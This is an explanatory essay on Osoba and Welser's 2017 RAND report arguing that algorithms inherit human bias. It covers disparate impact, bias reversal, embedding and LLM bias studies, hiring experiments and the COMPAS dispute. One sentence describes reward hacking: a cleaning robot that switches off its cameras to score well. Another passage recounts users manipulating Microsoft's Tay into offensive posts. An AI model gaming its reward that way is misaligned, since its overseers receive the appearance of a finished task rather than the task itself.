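# Osonde Osoba and William Welser IV's argument that algorithms inherit human bias

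## The 2017 report, its terms and the history behind it

Algorithms that learn from human data tend to pick up human biases. Applying the same procedure to everyone does not make such an algorithm's results objective or fair. Osonde Osoba and William Welser IV make this argument in *An Intelligence in Our Image* (2017), a 44-page report for the RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit that researches public policy.

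Both authors were engineers. Osoba earned a doctorate at the University of Southern California in 2013, according to its engineering school, USC Viterbi, and worked on artificial intelligence and privacy at RAND. In the RAND commentary *Keeping Artificial Intelligence Accountable to Humans* (2018), Osoba recalled trying as a teenager in Nigeria to build an AI of pure logic that would free people from human error. Weak computers and intermittent electricity ended the project. Eighteen years later, Osoba found the premise disappointing too. Welser spent eight years as an Air Force officer and engineer before joining RAND, where he ran a department of 350 research staff, according to his next employer, ReD Associates, which announced his hiring in *Merging Human Insight With Technological Foresight* (2018).

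The advisory board of RAND's Center for Global Risk and Security paid for the work, and RAND added money from fees it had earned on research for clients. Osoba and Welser wrote for the people who would have to choose and run automated systems in fields such as criminal justice, public works and welfare administration. They ran one small simulation of policing, but otherwise drew their argument from existing findings by lawyers, journalists and computer scientists.

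Osoba explained the timing to Herold (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias a Rising Concern for Ed-Tech Field, RAND Researchers Say*. AI researchers had long dismissed questions of bias as no concern of engineers. Osoba said that was tolerable for "commercial toys", but not once governments began to use algorithms in public policy.

Osoba and Welser use "artificial agent" for both algorithms and AI systems that decide or act on people's behalf. They worry as much about the people as about the agents. They borrow the term automation bias, meaning people's tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves, from a 2012 medical informatics review by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt. Georgetown University's CSET, a research center on security and emerging technology, warns that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into crucial mistakes. A flawed score does less harm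 if the official who reads it is ready to doubt it, but the popular image of algorithms as objective discourages doubt.

Osoba and Welser grant that human decisions are full of biases comparable to those of algorithms, and they do not claim that algorithms are more biased than people. But they think artificial agents make it harder to say who is accountable.

### What an algorithm is

Osoba and Welser trace the idea of an algorithm through three stages. The word comes from the name of al-Khwarizmi, a medieval Islamic scholar who wanted reliable step-by-step procedures for solving equations. In the 1930s the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing made the idea exact with their work on computable functions. They described an algorithm as a finite sequence of precise instructions that a computing system, including a human brain, can carry out. Recipes and the steps for working out a tax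 bill both fit this description.

Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy, Frank Rosenblatt and other AI pioneers of the next generation wanted machines that adapt to experience. A learning algorithm takes in data, produces an output, scores that output against some measure of performance, adjusts its internal model and repeats the process. Each step is still a rote instruction that Church and Turing would have recognized, but the resulting behavior depends on the data as well as the code.

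This changes what it means for the program to be correct. A programmer can check a fixed procedure against a rule, such as whether a tip calculator multiplies properly or a sorting program sorts the whole list. With a learning algorithm, a programmer can confirm that the code matches the design and still not know whether the program has learned the right thing. Osoba and Welser observe that designers tend to concentrate on the code, while the public cares about the learned behavior.

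Their example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from what users wrote to it and adapted to their inclinations. Some users realized they could steer it, and it was soon posting offensive statements. Tay launched on a Wednesday, and by Friday Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, had apologized (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). The code had worked as intended, and extensive testing under controlled conditions had raised no concerns. But the testers' conversations were nothing like the ones Tay had in public, and hostile users were able to exploit its ability to adapt, which was the point of the product.

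Tay illustrates the gap between correct code and correct behavior very well. It is a weaker example of inherited bias, because people set out to corrupt it. A credit model that learns from old loan files needs no saboteurs to go wrong. (Oddly, Osoba and Welser first bring Tay in as a success, next to Google's Go-playing program AlphaGo, and turn to its failure only a page later.)

### Error, bias and fairness

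Most algorithms offer only probabilistic guarantees of accuracy, so they will give some wrong answers even when the designer picks the right model and has perfect data. Osoba and Welser distinguish this ordinary statistical inaccuracy from systematic error, which recurs in a pattern because an assumption behind the model or the data is wrong.

In one of Osoba and Welser's cases, a city wanted to find potholes from data that residents' smartphones collected passively. If the software had missed one pothole in ten at random, every neighborhood would have lost about the same share of repairs, and further passes over the same street would have caught most of the ones it missed. But poorer residents were less likely to own smartphones, so potholes on their streets would have been left out of the data, and collecting more data from the same phones would not have added them.

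Systematic error does not have to affect one group more than others. Osoba and Welser also cite Google Flu Trends, which repeatedly misjudged the spread of flu across the United States, and the faulty formula for correlated loan defaults that financial firms relied on before the 2008 crash. They do not connect either example with unfair treatment.

Bias is harder to pin down because Osoba and Welser never define it formally and use the word in several senses. When they discuss an airline's booking system, it means commercial favoritism toward the sponsor. When they discuss COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, it means a racial difference in how often the score is wrong. In "automation bias", it means a fault in the human user. When they write that artificial agents will often learn human biases, "both good and bad", it can hardly mean more than a learned tendency,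 with no judgment implied.

The claim that algorithms inherit human bias is close to a truism if bias means any learned leaning, because a system that learns from human records has to reproduce patterns in those records to work at all. If bias means unfair treatment, the claim is substantial and needs evidence case by case.

Algorithmic bias is defined loosely outside RAND too. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gives a current definition that covers prejudicial, unjust or merely inaccurate outcomes that depend on race, gender or another attribute of a person or group. Birhane adds that scholars dispute the term itself. Some object that it makes racism or misogyny sound like an accidental side effect of technology.

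Osoba and Welser offer no general definition of fairness either. They come closest when discussing policing, where they expect enforcement to be proportional to crime across groups. This standard permits unequal outcomes, since a group that commits twice as much crime as another may fairly face twice as much enforcement. Its weakness is that nobody directly observes how much crime a group commits, because police records contain only the crime that police learn about.

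They also don't mean it to apply everywhere. An algorithm that keeps returning to places where it has found oil before might suit an oil company well, they point out, since no one is obliged to give every patch of ground equal attention.

Osoba and Welser call algorithms "misbehaving" when their results are incorrect, inequitable or dangerous, and they add at once that the term is a metaphor. They hold that moral judgment typically requires choice, empathy or agency in the actor, and that an artificial agent is not a moral actor because human specification determines what it does. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a difficult case for that last claim, since nobody at the company specified its offensive posts. The claim fits Tay only if specification includes the decision to let a program learn from strangers, and that leaves open how far a company is responsible for results it did not foresee. Osoba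 and Welser raise the matter in a footnote on liability and do not try to settle it.

### Automated decisions from SABRE to the credit score

Osoba and Welser begin their history with "Bias in Computer Systems", a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science goes back to earlier critics, Joseph Weizenbaum and the philosopher Langdon Winner. Weizenbaum developed an early computer system for Bank of America in the 1950s and came to think that computerized banking cemented existing hierarchies. In the 1970s and 1980s, Winner attacked the idea that technology is neutral.

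Friedman and Nissenbaum's lasting contribution was to classify bias by its source, a classification Osoba and Welser cite without explaining. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices and carries over into the computer system. Technical bias comes from technical constraints. Emergent bias arises in the context of use, so a program may show no sign of it at release.

SABRE, sponsored by American Airlines, was one of the first computer systems to list and route flights in the United States. Travel agents typed in a query and got back a list of flights, which had to be split into pages for technical reasons. American used this to its commercial advantage. Its own flights always appeared on the first page, even when a competitor had a cheaper or more direct one, and competitors' flights often landed on the second page or later, where agents rarely looked. This could work even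 if every entry was accurate. The company's employees called the practice "screen science". Antitrust proceedings eventually forced American to make the system more transparent.

The second case is the program that matches new doctors with hospitals for their residencies. It used a version of the stable matching algorithm that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. A matching is stable when no hospital and applicant would both rather have each other than the partners they got. There can be more than one stable matching, and each can favor a different side. Say hospital A prefers Xu and hospital B prefers Young, while Xu would rather go to B and Young would rather go to A. Giving both hospitals their favorites is stable because neither hospital would agree to a swap, and giving both applicants theirs is stable because neither applicant would. Whoever writes the algorithm decides which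 side gets its first choices.

Until the mid-1990s, the program matching medical students with hospitals favored the hospitals. It guaranteed them their best acceptable choices but guaranteed students only an acceptable place, which was sometimes their least acceptable one. It also favored single residents over married ones. The economist Alvin Roth then changed the algorithm.

The British Nationality Act Program encoded the United Kingdom's citizenship law, and its bias came from the statute. The act had fairness problems of its own, and Osoba and Welser write that any faithful implementation inherited "and thus magnified" them. A faithful implementation would inherit those problems, but it would not necessarily magnify them. Osoba and Welser give no separate argument that it would, though their other complaint comes close. They say the program gave nonexpert users authoritative answers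 that were procedurally correct but hid options the act left open to them. On this description, the program fits all three of Friedman and Nissenbaum's categories of bias. The statute's unfairness was preexisting, the loss of nuance when programmers turned law into exact rules was technical, and the harm to laypeople who treated the output as final emerged in use.

None of these three systems learned from data. They are good evidence that a procedure can be consistent and still biased, but they don't support the claim that algorithms absorb bias by learning. The examples for that claim come later, with the internet.

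Google's autocomplete suggests endings for a half-typed search, which it learns from what earlier users typed. Nick Diakopoulos, a journalism researcher who studies algorithms, documented defamatory and bigoted suggestions, with searches on transgender issues as a consistent example. Germany came to hold Google partly responsible for autocomplete's suggestions. In 2013, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found a related pattern in advertising, where searches for certain types of names brought up ads for bail bonds and criminal record checks. The later RAND commentary describes these more explicitly as names that people more often identify as belonging to Black people.

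Osoba and Welser treat Sweeney's result as a case of learned association. Autocomplete fits that description because it learns from past queries, but it is less clear that the advertisements do. The same pattern could appear because the system had learned which advertisements users click on or because advertisers had chosen to buy those names, and a remedy for one cause would do little about the other.

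Scores for credit and reputation come last and matter most. A bad score can lose someone a loan or a job, while a bad recommendation from a recreational system, Osoba and Welser remark, may send them on a bad date. The law professors Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale wrote in 2014 of a "scored society", in which opaque and largely unregulated algorithms rate people's credit, criminal risk and employability, and the ratings govern access to opportunity. They argued that credit scoring had lent legitimacy to bias already present in the data and the software rather than reducing discrimination. They also objected on due process grounds, because people could not count on the scores being accurate or on having any redress for errors.

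### Disparate impact

Much of this harm is unintended, and the term for unintended discrimination in American employment law is disparate impact. Osoba and Welser took the term from Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who had applied it to data mining in a 2016 law review article. The doctrine goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971).

Duke Power's generating station in Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Before the Civil Rights Act took effect in July 1965, the company openly confined Black workers to its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the four departments reserved for whites. The company then dropped the racial rule, but it now required a high school diploma to transfer out of Labor. New employees who wanted to work in any other department also had to pass two aptitude tests.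 The cutoffs were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed. Neither test measured the ability to do a particular job at the plant. White employees who had started before the diploma rule continued to do satisfactory work and win promotions.

The lower courts found no proof of a racial purpose, and the company had applied its requirements to both races alike. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, because both requirements disqualified Black applicants at a substantially higher rate and nobody had shown that either was significantly related to job performance. The justices held that the Act forbids neutral practices that "freeze" the results of earlier discrimination, even if the employer has good intentions. Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion, as reprinted in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*,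 gives the test as "business necessity". An employer who can show that a requirement relates to the work may keep it, since Congress had not promised anyone a job regardless of qualifications.

The idea of disparate impact suits a critique of algorithms because Duke Power's rule was a simple procedure that treated identical inputs identically and still carried an old injustice forward. Osoba and Welser, following Barocas and Selbst, use the term for the systematic disadvantage that an artificial agent imposes on a subgroup through patterns it learned by reasonable-looking procedures. Their definition has no counterpart to the legal defense of business necessity. In court, an unequal result opens the inquiry and the employer then gets to justify the practice, whereas Osoba and Welser already count the unequal result as disparate impact. They do consider justification in policing, where they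 would accept unequal enforcement that matched unequal crime, but not in credit or advertising.

The disparate-impact doctrine has since lost the federal government's support. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act of 1991, but in April 2025 President Trump directed agencies to give such claims low priority. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, are unconstitutional because they press employers to discriminate by race. Under its opinion, an employer need only show that a hiring test is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose, while the person suing must prove that the test caused the disparity and name an equally effective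 alternative with less unequal results.

The statute has not changed, and Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact suits. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the 1964 Act's test for any screening device, whether it measures what the job requires, applies equally to software that scores résumés.

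## How algorithms come to carry human bias

A program can treat everyone alike and still disadvantage a group. Osoba and Welser's explanation starts with the program's "data diet", their name for the data a learning algorithm takes in. People produce most of the data about social life through what they write, whom they hire and whom they arrest, so the data contain their prejudices. A learning algorithm picks up these prejudices with the other patterns in the data because it cannot distinguish prejudice from fact. Automating the learning step therefore does not remove human bias from the results.

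Algorithms can inherit human bias even when limited human direction seems like a reason to trust their objectivity. Osoba and Welser call this the paradox of artificial agency. They expect the problem to grow, because the scale and complexity of modern data push designers toward more autonomous learning. One of their examples is Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which took in some unsavory data and swore so much that its makers had to correct it.

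Less human direction removes the judgment of whoever would otherwise have decided each case, along with a person who might have noticed that something was off. The judgment of everyone who contributed to the data remains. This part of the argument seems sound. Its weak point is the step from biased data to a result with the same bias in the same direction, which Osoba and Welser support mostly with examples.

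### Causes with and without prejudice

Osoba and Welser list causes besides the data diet, and several of them can do harm without any human prejudice.

In social matters, people often disagree about ground truth, the standard for judging whether an output is correct. Whether an autocomplete suggestion is acceptable, for example, depends on the society that reads it, so the designer has to aim for social acceptability as well as performance. These goals usually conflict to some degree, because hiding or blurring an informative variable for fairness weakens the predictions. The choice of standard can also introduce prejudice. A company that defines a good employee by supervisors' ratings brings in whatever biases the supervisors have, while one that counts sales may bring in fewer.

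Social norms are also fuzzy, a term Osoba and Welser use in the logician Lotfi Zadeh's technical sense, for sets that things belong to by degrees, like the temperatures people call warm. Swearing, for example, is fine in some company but not in others. A program that reasons with numbers needs careful design to reproduce such norms, and its designers can get them wrong without any ill will.

Algorithms can also carry cultural assumptions. Platforms such as Twitter and Google+ flagged or deleted accounts whose names looked false, and they relied heavily on traditional Western naming practices to judge the names. This led them to flag real people with unfamiliar names. The parochial assumption behind the procedure is a human bias of a sort, though it didn't require anyone to dislike the people affected.

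Deleting race or sex from the data often fails to remove bias because of proxy variables. A proxy is a permitted variable from which an algorithm can partly infer a forbidden one, or another sensitive fact about a person. Osoba and Welser's example is the ZIP code, which can stand in for income. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes a résumé-ranking model at Amazon that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". A proxy lets through prejudice that was already in the labels, the recorded outcomes that the algorithm learns to predict. Proxies also make regulation harder, because it is easier to ban the explicit use of race than a probabilistic guess at it. According to the law professor Frank Pasquale, whom Osoba and Welser cite, firms that combine data sets already exploit this loophole.

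A reward function is the score that measures how well an agent is doing during training. A badly specified one can cause problems that have nothing to do with prejudice. For example, a cleaning robot scored on seeing as little dirt as possible can do very well by switching off its cameras. People similarly game credit scores when they learn which irrelevant, easily manipulated signals go into them.

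Small samples don't need prejudice either. Suppose that 10% of borrowers in every group default, and that a lender estimates each group's rate from n past borrowers. The standard error, which is the typical size of the mistake, is √(0.1 × 0.9 / n). For a group with 10,000 past borrowers that comes to 0.3 percentage points, and for a group with 100 it comes to 3 points. The lender's estimate for the large group will nearly always fall between 9.4% and 10.6%, but for the small group anything from 4% to 16% would be unremarkable. (Osoba and Welser write that error often varies "in inverse proportion" to sample size, which is loose. It falls with the square root, so a hundred times the data cuts the error to a tenth.)

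The small group is about as likely to get a flattering estimate as a harsh one. But the lender applies the same estimate to all its members, so a harsh one puts them at a systematic disadvantage until somebody collects more data. Prejudice may explain why the sample is small, if earlier lenders turned the group away. Osoba and Welser give the real example of Yahoo's automatic image tagger, which attached racist labels to pictures. They blame the uneven demographic makeup of its training data.

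"Inherits" therefore describes only part of the list. It fits the data diet and the proxies that pass a bias along, sometimes fits contested standards and cultural assumptions, and does not fit gamed rewards or sampling error. As in the pothole case, more records of the same kind would correct random error but not prejudice in the labels.

### When biased decisions favor their victims

The usual slogan for the data-diet argument is "bias in, bias out". Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, tested it with a standard economic model of discrimination. In their model, police officers estimate how likely a pedestrian is to be carrying contraband and search anyone above a threshold. Biased officers set a lower threshold for one group. Officers also notice things that are never recorded, such as how a person behaves, and the records show whether someone was carrying contraband only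 if that person was searched.

An invented example shows what follows. Suppose groups A and B are exactly alike. In each, a fifth of the people have a 5% chance of carrying contraband, and the other fifths have chances of 15%, 25%, 35% and 45%, for an average of 25%. Officers judge these chances correctly, from behavior nobody writes down. They search members of group A at 10% suspicion but members of group B only at 30%, so they search four-fifths of A and two-fifths of B. An algorithm that knows only which group a person belongs to would then learn one of these sets of numbers, depending on its label:

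| What the algorithm predicts | Whose records it learns from | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether police searched the person | Everyone | 80% | 40% |
| Whether police found contraband, counting unsearched people as clean | Everyone | 24% | 16% |
| Whether a search found contraband | Searched people only | 30% | 40% |

The algorithm that predicts searches rates group A as twice as suspicious as group B, so it inherits the officers' bias. The one that learns from the results of searches ranks group B as more suspicious, because officers searched people in that group only on strong grounds, and such searches find something more often. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. Counting everyone the police did not search as clean brings the original bias back.

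Their general proof assumes that officers search a pedestrian when E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR. Y is 1 if the person has contraband, X is what the records show, U is what only the officer sees, and R is 1 for Black pedestrians. The threshold for searching white pedestrians is c, and τ measures the officers' bias, which lowers the threshold for Black pedestrians. As τ rises, an algorithm trained on completed searches estimates a lower or unchanged risk for Black pedestrians and the same risk for white ones.

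Rambachan and Roth only compare an algorithm trained on biased searches with one trained on less biased searches, and they do not say that either is fair. In the example, officers pick out suspicious people to search, so the estimates for both groups are too high. The estimate for group A is less inflated, and it would be exactly right if officers searched everyone in A.

A hiring manager who holds Black applicants to a higher standard hires only the unusually good ones, so an algorithm that learns from employees' job performance will rate later Black applicants more highly. An algorithm that learns from the manager's hiring decisions instead will copy the manager's bias. Hiring software commonly learns from such decisions, according to research that Rambachan and Roth cite.

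They tested the theory on New York City's stop-and-frisk records for 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They selectively deleted searches to create artificial data sets with different degrees of bias, and they hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the algorithm. As the bias grew, the algorithm placed fewer Black pedestrians in the top half of predicted risk when it was trained on what searches found, but more when it was trained on either of the other two labels.

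The result also complicates the argument about proxies. If the permitted variables fully reveal race, an algorithm that isn't given race will reverse the bias just as one that is given it does. If they reveal race only partly, the effect can go in either direction.

Rambachan and Roth assume that officers report honestly what they find. An officer who planted evidence on Black pedestrians, or ignored it on white ones, would corrupt the label itself. They also treat bias as a lower threshold combined with accurate judgment, and they accept that officers who rely on stereotypes might produce different results. Still, their model separates records of what people decided from records of what happened afterwards, a distinction Osoba and Welser do not make when they discuss biased data. Prejudice affects both kinds of record, but an algorithm trained on one can end up biased in the opposite direction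 from an algorithm trained on the other.

### What algorithms learn from text

Text is more like a record of decisions than a record of outcomes. An algorithm trained on text learns to reproduce what people wrote, with no later outcome to correct it, so algorithms should inherit human bias most directly from text.

Osoba and Welser took their evidence for this from a preprint by Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. The three computer scientists adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can. Most people sort faster when pleasant words share a response key with flowers than with insects, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of association.

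A computer has no comparable reaction time, so the researchers used word embeddings. An embedding turns each word into a list of numbers, here 300, that reflects which other words tend to appear near it. Words from similar contexts get similar lists, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity. A word's association with pleasantness is its average cosine with a set of pleasant words minus its average cosine with a set of unpleasant ones. The effect size is the difference between two groups of words on this measure, in standard deviations, with a maximum of 2.

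Caliskan and colleagues used existing word embeddings trained on a web crawl of 840 billion words and other tokens. Flowers were more closely associated with pleasant words than insects were (effect size 1.50), as were European American names compared with African American names (1.41). Male names were more closely associated with career words, relative to family words, than female names were (1.81). The corresponding effect sizes in human tests were 1.35, 1.17 and 0.72, but Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets directly because their "subjects" were words, not people. They replicated every association they tested. The embeddings also tracked the actual share of women in 50 American occupations, with a correlation of 0.90.

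That last number is a problem for anyone who wants a program to learn facts without prejudices, because the same procedure picked up both. The preprint therefore defined prejudice as a bias that people can identify only by its harmful effects.

*Science* published the work in April 2017, the month of the RAND report, as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. The preprint's title had included the word "necessarily", which the *Science* title dropped. Osoba and Welser worked from the preprint and wrote that automated methods "necessarily learn human biases" from language. The experiments fit the later title better, because they show that widely used embeddings absorbed these associations but cannot show that every possible method must. The *Science* text still predicts that any system able to understand and produce language will acquire historic cultural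 associations. The researchers also did not test a decision. To compare their results with discrimination in hiring, they used a name's closeness to pleasant words as a proxy for an invitation to interview.

### Hidden associations in current language models

Modern chatbots are trained in two stages, a complication Osoba and Welser did not have to consider. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to give helpful and acceptable answers, which they call post-training or alignment. The data-diet argument applies most directly to the base model. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models clearly favored their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the further-trained models did. This is consistent with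 the bias coming from the data and later training being able to reduce it.

But a model that has learned not to say prejudiced things may still make prejudiced associations. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models lists of words such as "home" and "management" and asked them to write a name, such as Julia or Ben, after each. Of 21 stereotypes, 15 produced significant bias in the expected direction. According to *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the models' associations also predicted their choices in related decision tasks.

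Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, reran those fifteen to see whether reasoning before answering reduces a model's bias. They scored each response from −1 to 1, with 0 for no bias. Reasoning cut the average score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.41 and its reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, but because these are different models, reasoning may not account for the whole gap. The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed (0.52 to 0.49), and that of Meta's Llama 3.3 remained 0.46.

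The researchers only switched a setting in Claude, so the associations were presumably still in the model and simply affected its answers less often. Reasoning brought no similar reduction for words that are unrelated to social groups but have good or bad connotations because of the words they usually appear with. For example, "cause" tends to appear near words like "damage". Perhaps reasoning lets a model's training against prejudice take effect, rather than weakening learned associations in general.

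Tests with medical vocabulary give similar results. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports an average bias score of 0.38 over 12,000 runs, with race the highest category at 0.61. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.45, about twice the 0.22 of a very small Qwen model. If models learn stereotypes from text, those that learn better may well pick up more of them.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of data with later training in *Aligned but Blind*. They gave 9,232 prompts about racial stereotypes to the base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B. Alignment reduced biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1% when the model was asked outright whether it agreed with a stereotype. But it raised biased pairings from 64.1% to 91.4% when the model was asked to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Random pairing would give 50%.

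Sun and colleagues attribute this to a kind of color-blindness. The aligned model tends to read "black" in an ambiguous list as a color, so it does not apply its safeguards about race. When they overwrote a smaller Llama model's internal representation of the two words with one from an explicitly racial context, biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. But a model that reads "black" as a color and pairs it with "revolver" may not be expressing a view about race, since revolvers often are black. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model's figure was 38.5%, below the neutral point. The base model's 64.1% appears to be inherited from its data. The jump to 91.4% came from later training, and how much of it is racial remains debatable.

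### Hiring experiments

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen models screen invented applicants for about 6,000 real American job postings. The applicants came in pairs that differed only in name, one typical of white Americans and one of Black Americans, and each model judged 24,024 pairs with a single "yes" or "no". The method copies a field experiment on 108 large American companies, in which employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names.

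GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, behaved much like the employers and favored white names by 2.12 points. Of the thirteen later models, none significantly favored white names and nine significantly favored Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, although two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with results for sex favored women, Claude 3 Haiku by as much as 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

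This should not happen if models simply pass on the hiring preferences of the society whose text they learn from. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overshot and has since moved closer to neutral. That is plausible, but they compared finished products rather than the same model before and after post-training, so a change in the training data could also explain the result. Their 2023 results also come from a single model, and they switched off reasoning in models that offered it. The result resembles bias reversal but is not what Rambachan and Roth mean by the term, because their mechanism requires records of how past hires performed, and nothing in the experiment suggests that such records were the cause.

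Other hiring studies only partly agree. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test called JobFair, in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. GPT-3.5 was biased against men in all the industries tested, while Gao and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a large experiment by An and colleagues in which, among candidates with comparable qualifications, female names got higher scores but Black male names got lower ones. Employers have disfavored both women and Black men, so neither simple inheritance of that bias nor a general overcorrection for it explains the result.

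Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers ask the question. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarizes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran that varied only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical care. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after statistical correction. Whether a model was asked to rate applicants or rank them mattered about as much as the applicants' demographics. A model that shows no bias in tests with names may still be biased in other ways. The same paper cites research in which models made covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that safeguards work best when race is obvious.

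Language models also have at least one bias with no clear human source. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between comparable items, including consumer goods and academic papers, with one item described by a person and the other by a language model. The models picked the item with the machine-written description more often than human judges did. An employer who used such a model to screen applicants might end up favoring those who used a chatbot to write their cover letters.

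## The criminal justice evidence: COMPAS and predictive policing

Osoba and Welser's only extended case study is the American criminal justice system, where people can lose their freedom because of a wrong prediction. They rely on journalists' findings about COMPAS, a score that estimates the risk of reoffending, and on their own small simulation of policing.

### ProPublica's figures

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published the COMPAS findings in May 2016. Its reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to hold in jail until trial.

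COMPAS produces one score for reoffending of any kind and another for violent crime. Both run from 1 to 10, and the software labels 1 to 4 as low risk. The reporters treated any higher score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They matched names and birth dates to court records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor violations.

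| | Any crime: Black | Any crime: white | Violent crime: Black | Violent crime: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% | 14% | 9% |
| Flagged (score of 5 or more) | 59% | 35% | 41% | 20% |
| False positive rate: flagged, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% | 38% | 18% |
| False negative rate: not flagged, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% | 38% | 63% |
| Precision: rearrested, among those flagged | 63% | 59% | 21% | 17% |

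Both scores wrongly flagged Black defendants about twice as often as white ones, and both missed white reoffenders more often than Black ones.

Osoba and Welser quote only the results for violent crime. They don't mention that four out of five people flagged by the violent-crime score had no arrest for a violent crime in the next two years. They also present the figures as evidence about sentencing and parole and write of "convicts", although everyone in ProPublica's sample was awaiting trial.

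### The case for COMPAS

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS and now calls itself Equivant, disputed the analysis. Its *Response to ProPublica* maintains that the scores are equally accurate for both races when measured with the correct statistics. Northpointe preferred precision, the last row of the table, where the two races differ by only four percentage points.

In September 2016, the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reached a similar conclusion from ProPublica's own data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They checked whether a given score meant the same thing for Black and white defendants in a sample of 5,278. Among people with low scores, police rearrested 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants. The figures were 56% and 53% for medium scores, and 75% and 73% for high scores. So a judge who read a score without knowing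 the defendant's race would not have been badly misled about the chance of a new arrest.

Some of their other objections are weaker. They criticize ProPublica for grouping medium scores with high ones, and they show that false positive rates fall sharply if only high scores count as a flag. The rates drop to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones, but the ratio between them rises from about two to nearly three. ProPublica had run the same check and got similar results.

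Flores and colleagues also worried about what would replace the scores. They thought statistical instruments could help reduce the prison population, and decades of research had found that such instruments predict reoffending better than professional judgment alone. Osoba and Welser never compare COMPAS with judges deciding without it.

### Why the measures conflict

Neither side had its numbers wrong. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how they fit together with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

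FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the positive predictive value, also called precision. FNR is the false negative rate, so 1 − FNR is the share of reoffenders that the score detects.

A risk score can be equally precise and equally sensitive in two groups and still wrongly flag people who do not reoffend more than twice as often in one group as in the other. In a hypothetical example, each group has 1,000 people. In both groups, 60% of the people flagged reoffend, and the score flags 60% of those who reoffend. If 500 people in the first group reoffend, the score correctly flags 300 and wrongly flags 200, or 40% of the 500 who do not reoffend. If 300 people in the second group reoffend, it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 120, or 17% of the 700 who do not reoffend.

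The base rates in Broward County were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so any score with equal precision had to have unequal error rates of some kind. The Black false positive rate was 1.9 times the white one. Under the identity, this ratio is roughly the product of three factors: 1.6 from the difference in base rates, 1.4 from the higher detection rate for Black reoffenders, and 0.85 from the slightly higher precision for Black defendants.

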